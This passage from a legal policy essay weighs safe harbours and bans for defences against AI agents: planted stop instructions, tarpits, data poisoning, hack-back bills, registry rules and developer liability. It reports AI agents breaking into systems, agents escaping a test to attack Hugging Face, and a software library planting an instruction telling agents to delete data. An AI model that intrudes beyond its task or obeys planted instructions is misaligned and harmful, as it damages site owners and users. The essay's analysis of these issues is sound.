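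If nobody told an agent to break in, there may be no crime to prosecute. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, said in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) that he would not look at a CFAA charge for such incidents under present law. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon, thinks only the first company this happened to could claim not to have known the danger. Kajunju has a point, but knowing that agents sometimes break in is not quite the same as intending a particular break-in.

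These arguments support some defences much better than others. The need for speed best supports defences that are already in place when the agent arrives, such as text in a decoy password. It is a poor argument for hacking back, because a careful victim needs time to find out whose computer they are about to enter. The cost of suing is a reason to protect blocking and tarpits, but a weaker reason to protect poisoned data, which neither compensates the site owner nor reduces the load on their server.

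### The case for restriction

Defenders may hit the wrong target. Cooper and colleagues accept that victims have become much better at identifying attackers but still see a serious risk to innocent parties. With AI agents, even a correctly identified computer may belong to someone who only gave the agent a harmless task.

Another worry is escalation. Just Security's *Hacking Back in Black* points out that hacking back is illegal in most countries where American companies would do it. Those countries might seek to extradite the people responsible, or let their own companies hack American networks in return. This is a strong objection to entering foreign computers but hardly applies to a tarpit. Planted text could cause a milder kind of escalation. If many websites plant hostile instructions, developers will train their agents to ignore any instructions they find on websites, perhaps including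 polite requests to leave.

Damage to shared data and software can easily go without a legal remedy. If someone corrupts a public dataset or hides an instruction in a popular software library, thousands of people have to check their work, but few lose enough to sue. This is a reason to adopt a general rule rather than rely on individual claims.

A criminal caught planting an instruction that steals passwords might claim to be a defender trying to identify an intruder. A safe harbour should therefore depend more on where a measure is placed and what it does, which a court can check, than on the defender's stated intent.

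### What the hack-back bill would have allowed

The *Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act* (2017), a bill that Representatives Tom Graves and Kyrsten Sinema introduced in the US Congress, is the best-known attempt to legalise hacking back. It would have given victims of a "persistent unauthorized intrusion" a defence to prosecution under the CFAA if they entered the attacker's computer to gather information. The defence would have applied only if they did so to identify the attacker, disrupt continuing activity against their own network, or study the attacker's methods to improve future defences.

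The bill required victims to notify an FBI task force and receive an acknowledgement before acting. The notice had to describe the breach, the target, and the steps they would take to preserve evidence and protect other people's computers. The defence did not cover anyone who intentionally destroyed another person's information, recklessly caused injury or financial loss, endangered public health or safety, or affected certain government computers. People harmed by a counterattack could still sue, and the protection would have expired after two years.

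A separate exception covered beacons, pieces of code that report their location after an intruder copies them from the victim's computer. It did not cover beacons that destroyed data, impaired the essential functions of the attacker's computer or deliberately created a way into it.

The bill would have done little to help Hugging Face during the July attack. The attack lasted four days, so there was time to notify the FBI. But the agents were using a Modal customer's application as a base, and the bill's defence excluded intentionally gaining "intrusive or remote access" to an intermediary's computer. Hugging Face's engineers could have deleted their own stolen data without breaking the rule against destruction, but they could not have entered the customer's application to do it.

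The bill also fits planted text badly. Its main legal defence was for people who access an attacker's computer, which someone who plants text doesn't do. A stop instruction works much like a beacon, since both sit on the defender's system until an intruder takes them, but the bill's exception for beacons covered only identifying the source of an intrusion. The bill would therefore have protected some break-ins but not planted text, which is a much milder measure.

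### Why it failed

The 2017 bill died in a House subcommittee, according to LegiScan's *US HB4036* (2017). Graves introduced a nearly identical *Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act* (2019), but neither version received a floor vote, according to The Cipher Brief. The Cipher Brief criticizes Congress for never deciding, in forty years, whether a victim may interrupt a data theft in progress.

Congress never voted on the bill, so there is no official reason for its failure, but both sides had reasons to object to it. Cooper and colleagues recall that officials at the National Security Agency and the Justice Department were sceptical. An article in Just Security described its terms as vague. For instance, it was unclear whether "persistent" referred to one long intrusion or several short ones. The bill also seemed to allow some reconnaissance on an intermediary's computer while forbidding the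 access needed to do it. Several exclusions applied only to intentional harm, which left careless victims free to take bigger risks.

Companies that wanted to hack back would not have gained much certainty either. Prosecutors could still have charged them and left them to prove the defence in court. State hacking laws, federal wiretapping law and foreign law would still have applied.

Just Security suggested that the FBI should approve each operation, with some techniques cleared in advance so that victims would not have to wait during an attack. It also cited a proposal from George Washington University to license a small number of skilled firms. These changes would make hacking back safer, but a small website could hardly afford such a firm.

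### The proposals of 2025 and 2026

More recent proposals would give the government much more control over the choice of targets. Representative David Schweikert's Scam Farms Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act of 2025 would revive letters of marque, the commissions that governments once gave private ships to capture enemy vessels. According to Lawfare, it is more specific than the 2019 bill because the president would have to identify the criminal groups. The bill went to the House Foreign Affairs Committee.

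Senator Mike Lee introduced a broader version on 15 July 2026, according to his office's announcement, *Lee Bill Authorizes American Hackers to Fight Foreign Cyberattacks* (2026). His *Cyber Letters of Marque and Reprisal Act* would let the president commission private hackers to disrupt foreign attackers named on a public list and seize their assets. The hackers would have to post a bond and keep a log of their activities for at least five years, and they could not knowingly operate against Americans.

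Lee's bill would also bar lawsuits over anything a letter expressly authorises. The 2017 bill was fairer to bystanders because it let them sue. Under Lee's bill, the owner of a hijacked computer might have no remedy in an American court, and the bill does not require any forfeited bond to go to the person harmed.

In August, without waiting for Congress, the White House issued a presidential memorandum, *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026). It sets up a programme in which vetted American companies, under federal control, may attack foreign criminal groups. Officials must approve every operation in writing. The government may require a company to put up at least $1 million, which it would forfeit if it broke its contract. A company that discovers it has mistakenly hit an American's computer must stop, limit the intrusion and notify the government.

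Companies still worry about legal liability. CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, recommends that Congress give participants blanket legal protection at first and review it after a year. It also recommends that the government provide a list of permitted targets, because distinguishing criminals from foreign states can take months. DiMolfetta's *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (2026) reports that by mid-October, officials were still preparing to staff the programme and had not settled how to pay or protect the companies.

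The programme might be useful against organised crime, but it wouldn't have helped Hugging Face or DseWiki, because OpenAI is neither foreign nor a criminal gang. It doesn't address accidents by American AI companies, and its approvals are too slow for an attack that takes minutes.

### A safe harbour that already exists

The CFAA has no exemption for victims, but the US Congress created a limited one in the *Cybersecurity Act of 2015*. The Act lets a private entity operate a "defensive measure" on its own system to protect its rights or property, "notwithstanding any other provision of law". The measure must detect, prevent or reduce a known or suspected threat or weakness. It may not destroy someone else's system or data, make them unusable, give unauthorised access to them or substantially harm them.

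The rule is untested on planted text, but it seems to protect roughly the right defences. A stop instruction in a decoy password probably qualifies, because it sits on the company's own system and does no substantial harm elsewhere. The active mode of Mantis does not qualify, because it gives the defender access to another computer. Link's order in jqwik does not qualify either, regardless of the harm it does, because the library runs on its users' computers, not his. The Act does not treat a mere breach of a consumer website's terms as a threat, so it would not protect a shop that planted text against an unwanted shopping agent.

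This protection could also lapse, because a stopgap keeps the law in force only until 11 December 2026. Banks, utilities and other industries want it extended through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Its renewal probably matters more to ordinary defenders than any of the hack-back proposals.

### Where a better safe harbour could draw the line

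The table lists conditions from American laws or proposals, and its last column gives ways to adapt them to AI agents. These adaptations are inferences and do not come from any published proposal.

| Condition | Published version | Possible version for AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Limited effects | 2015 Act: the measure is on the defender's own system and does no substantial harm elsewhere | An agent may lose its current task but not its user's files |
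| Notice | 2017 bill: the FBI acknowledges a notice before the victim acts | Robots.txt marks a tarpit as off-limits; decoys need no individual warning |
| No destruction | 2017 bill: no intentional destruction of other people's information | Destruction by an agent that obeys the defender counts as the defender's own act |
| Recovery | 2026 memorandum: stop after a mistake and limit the intrusion | A stopped visitor learns why and can ask a person for access |
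| Reporting | 2017 bill: before acting; 2026 memorandum: after a mistake | Only after known harm to someone else's computer |

The 2015 Act allows a defence to have effects outside the defender's system as long as they are not substantial. This is more sensible than a ban on all outside effects, which would be simpler but too strict, because even an ordinary block makes somebody else's program fail. Lawmakers could make the Act clearer by stating that stopping an agent's current task is not substantial harm, unless the defender knows that the interruption could injure someone.

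A safe harbour should exclude anyone who intends a deletion or, following the British standard, recklessly risks one. If the ban on destruction depended on intent alone, a developer could always say that he expected agents to refuse.

Requiring people to notify the authorities in advance makes sense when they are about to enter someone else's computer. It would be useless for a trap that works automatically, and the FBI would not want a report from every site that blocks a crawler. A duty to report only known harm to outsiders would be much less burdensome, though small operators will often not know that they have caused any.

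Recovery is the condition that gets the least attention in hack-back proposals, because they mainly concern criminals. A site that stops visitors automatically will stop some innocent ones, and the explanation needs to reach them as well as their agents. A stop instruction could ask the agent to tell its user which site stopped it and how to contact that site. This would also reveal the trap to a real attacker, so a company might reasonably omit the request from a private password store, but a defender should include it on a public page even so.

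A safe harbour could also protect defenders from prosecution while leaving them liable for careless harm to bystanders, as the 2017 bill did. An owner who puts a stop instruction in a sensible place would face little risk from such claims.

### Prohibiting some defences

Khanna proposes amending the CFAA so that "exceeds authorized access" includes making an authorised system act outside its user's goals. This would close a gap in the law by covering people who trick agents into stealing data, and it would clearly cover jqwik's order. But it could also cover Mitchell Hashimoto's harmless marks on unread contributions, and perhaps a stop instruction aimed at a burglar's agent.

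A narrower offence would be better. It could forbid planting an instruction meant to make someone else's agent delete, alter or disclose data without the owner's permission. The CFAA's damage offence probably covers deletion already, but a specific rule would settle whether a sentence on a web page counts as a transmission.

A ban on data poisoning would be harder to write. A broad one would threaten artists who alter their own pictures, and in the United States it would raise free speech problems. Lawmakers could instead target people who submit deliberately faulty material to a shared dataset or code repository while presenting it as sound. The people who use those collections have usually done nothing to deserve the harm.

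### Making refusals binding

If AI companies had to obey a clear refusal, fewer site owners would want tarpits or poison. Sites would first need a shared way to state that refusal. In 2025 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards, formed a working group to define a shared vocabulary for AI preferences, so that a site could allow search but refuse training. The group's charter excludes enforcement, so even a finished standard would only make the request clearer. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists standards for declaring content intended for AI among the measures that may still be necessary.

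Europe has gone furthest towards giving such requests legal force, through its copyright opt-out and the AI Act. Companies that sign the Act's code of practice also promise to give copyright owners a contact for complaints and not to bypass technical barriers. Meta declined to sign in 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could start fining developers of general-purpose models in August 2026, which is much more useful to an artist than suing each company on their own.

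Whether a site's refusal is legally binding should depend on the kind of visitor. A binding refusal is easy to justify against a crawler that copies a whole site for commercial training. If the same rule covered user-directed agents, a dominant shop could exclude any assistant that ignored its advertisements, and disabled customers might lose a tool they need. Archives and researchers would need exceptions too. Lawmakers could start with bulk commercial copying and leave disputes like Amazon's to contract and competition law.

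Agents would also need to identify themselves for such rules to work. The IETF has begun work on a standard for signed identities, but signing remains voluntary. The Frontier Model Forum points out that existing identity systems assume predictable software acting for one known party, which doesn't describe an agent that delegates work to several others. A law could require commercial agents to identify the company that operates them without naming the user. Site owners would then know whom to contact about a badly behaved agent. Such a law would not have helped Hugging Face during the July attack, because agents that have escaped from a test are unlikely to sign their requests.

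### Rules for software registries

Registries can act faster than courts because they control distribution. In 2022, the registry npm removed sabotaged versions of the JavaScript library colors. Registries generally forbid malware, but those rules are easier to apply when the harmful part is code. jqwik 1.10.0 only printed a sentence, and someone could argue that a sentence isn't malware.

Registries could settle this by forbidding packages to tell agents to change or disclose a user's data, and by requiring authors to declare any other text addressed to agents. This rule is an inference from the jqwik case, not an existing proposal. It would still let an author ask agents to stay away. Automated scanners would miss some cleverly worded instructions, but a registry could remove a release once somebody reported it. Ramon Batllet reported the jqwik release within two days.

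Removing a bad release would not solve everything. Maven Central doesn't let authors alter a released version, so Link had to publish a new one, and projects set to use 1.10.0 would have kept it until someone changed the setting. Registries could also warn everyone who has downloaded a bad release, or at least the automated services that update the package for them.

### What developers should owe other people

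Developers can reduce the harm from planted instructions by making agents more resistant to them, but a legal duty to do so would have limits. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, got Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents to run malicious code while the agents were checking someone else's software for security problems. It argues that the weakness can't be fixed within the model. Khanna quotes OpenAI as saying that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be "fully 'solved'".

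The law therefore could not realistically require agents to be immune, but it could require reasonable precautions. Khanna suggests holding whoever deploys an agent liable for negligence. He cites the Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) 2003 settlement with the clothing company Guess over its failure to guard its website against SQL injection, another well-known attack. The Frontier Model Forum describes suitable precautions, such as restricting an agent's access and asking the user before an irreversible step. If a developer's agent had asked before deleting files, jqwik's order would have been much less dangerous, even if the model sometimes treated it as genuine.

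The EU's AI Act already requires high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to have appropriate protection against data poisoning, although the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone those rules. Most coding agents are outside that category. A wider duty should not let developers override artists. A developer that detects Nightshade in a picture can protect its users by discarding it, so it shouldn't be able to claim that the law required it to clean the picture and train on it.

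The law should also require developers to notify outsiders harmed by their agents. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators, but reporting to a regulator does not warn the victim. OpenAI confirmed the DseWiki episode only after Reuters published the story, and then promised rules for disclosing such cases. A binding duty to notify affected sites promptly would also weaken the case for sabotage, since an owner who knows whose agents are responsible can ask the developer to stop them.

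There has been less progress on compensation. Some experts who spoke to Johnson suggested that the FTC could treat unauthorised hacks as an unfair business practice and fine developers, but a fine does not necessarily compensate the victim. In the EU, a revised product liability law applies to software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It lets individuals claim for destroyed or corrupted data without proving carelessness, but they must show that the product was defective. Hugging Face could not use it, because it covers only individuals and excludes data used for professional purposes. In 2025, the Commission dropped a separate proposal on AI liability.

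Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that the reports on OpenAI's agents would read like a confession if one replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". Employers generally have to pay for wrongs employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. A similar rule for agents that a developer runs itself would let a victim recover compensation without proving what anyone at the company intended or overlooked. The rule would need to cover clean-up costs as well as physical damage, because DseWiki's main loss was the evenings its moderator spent deleting pages.
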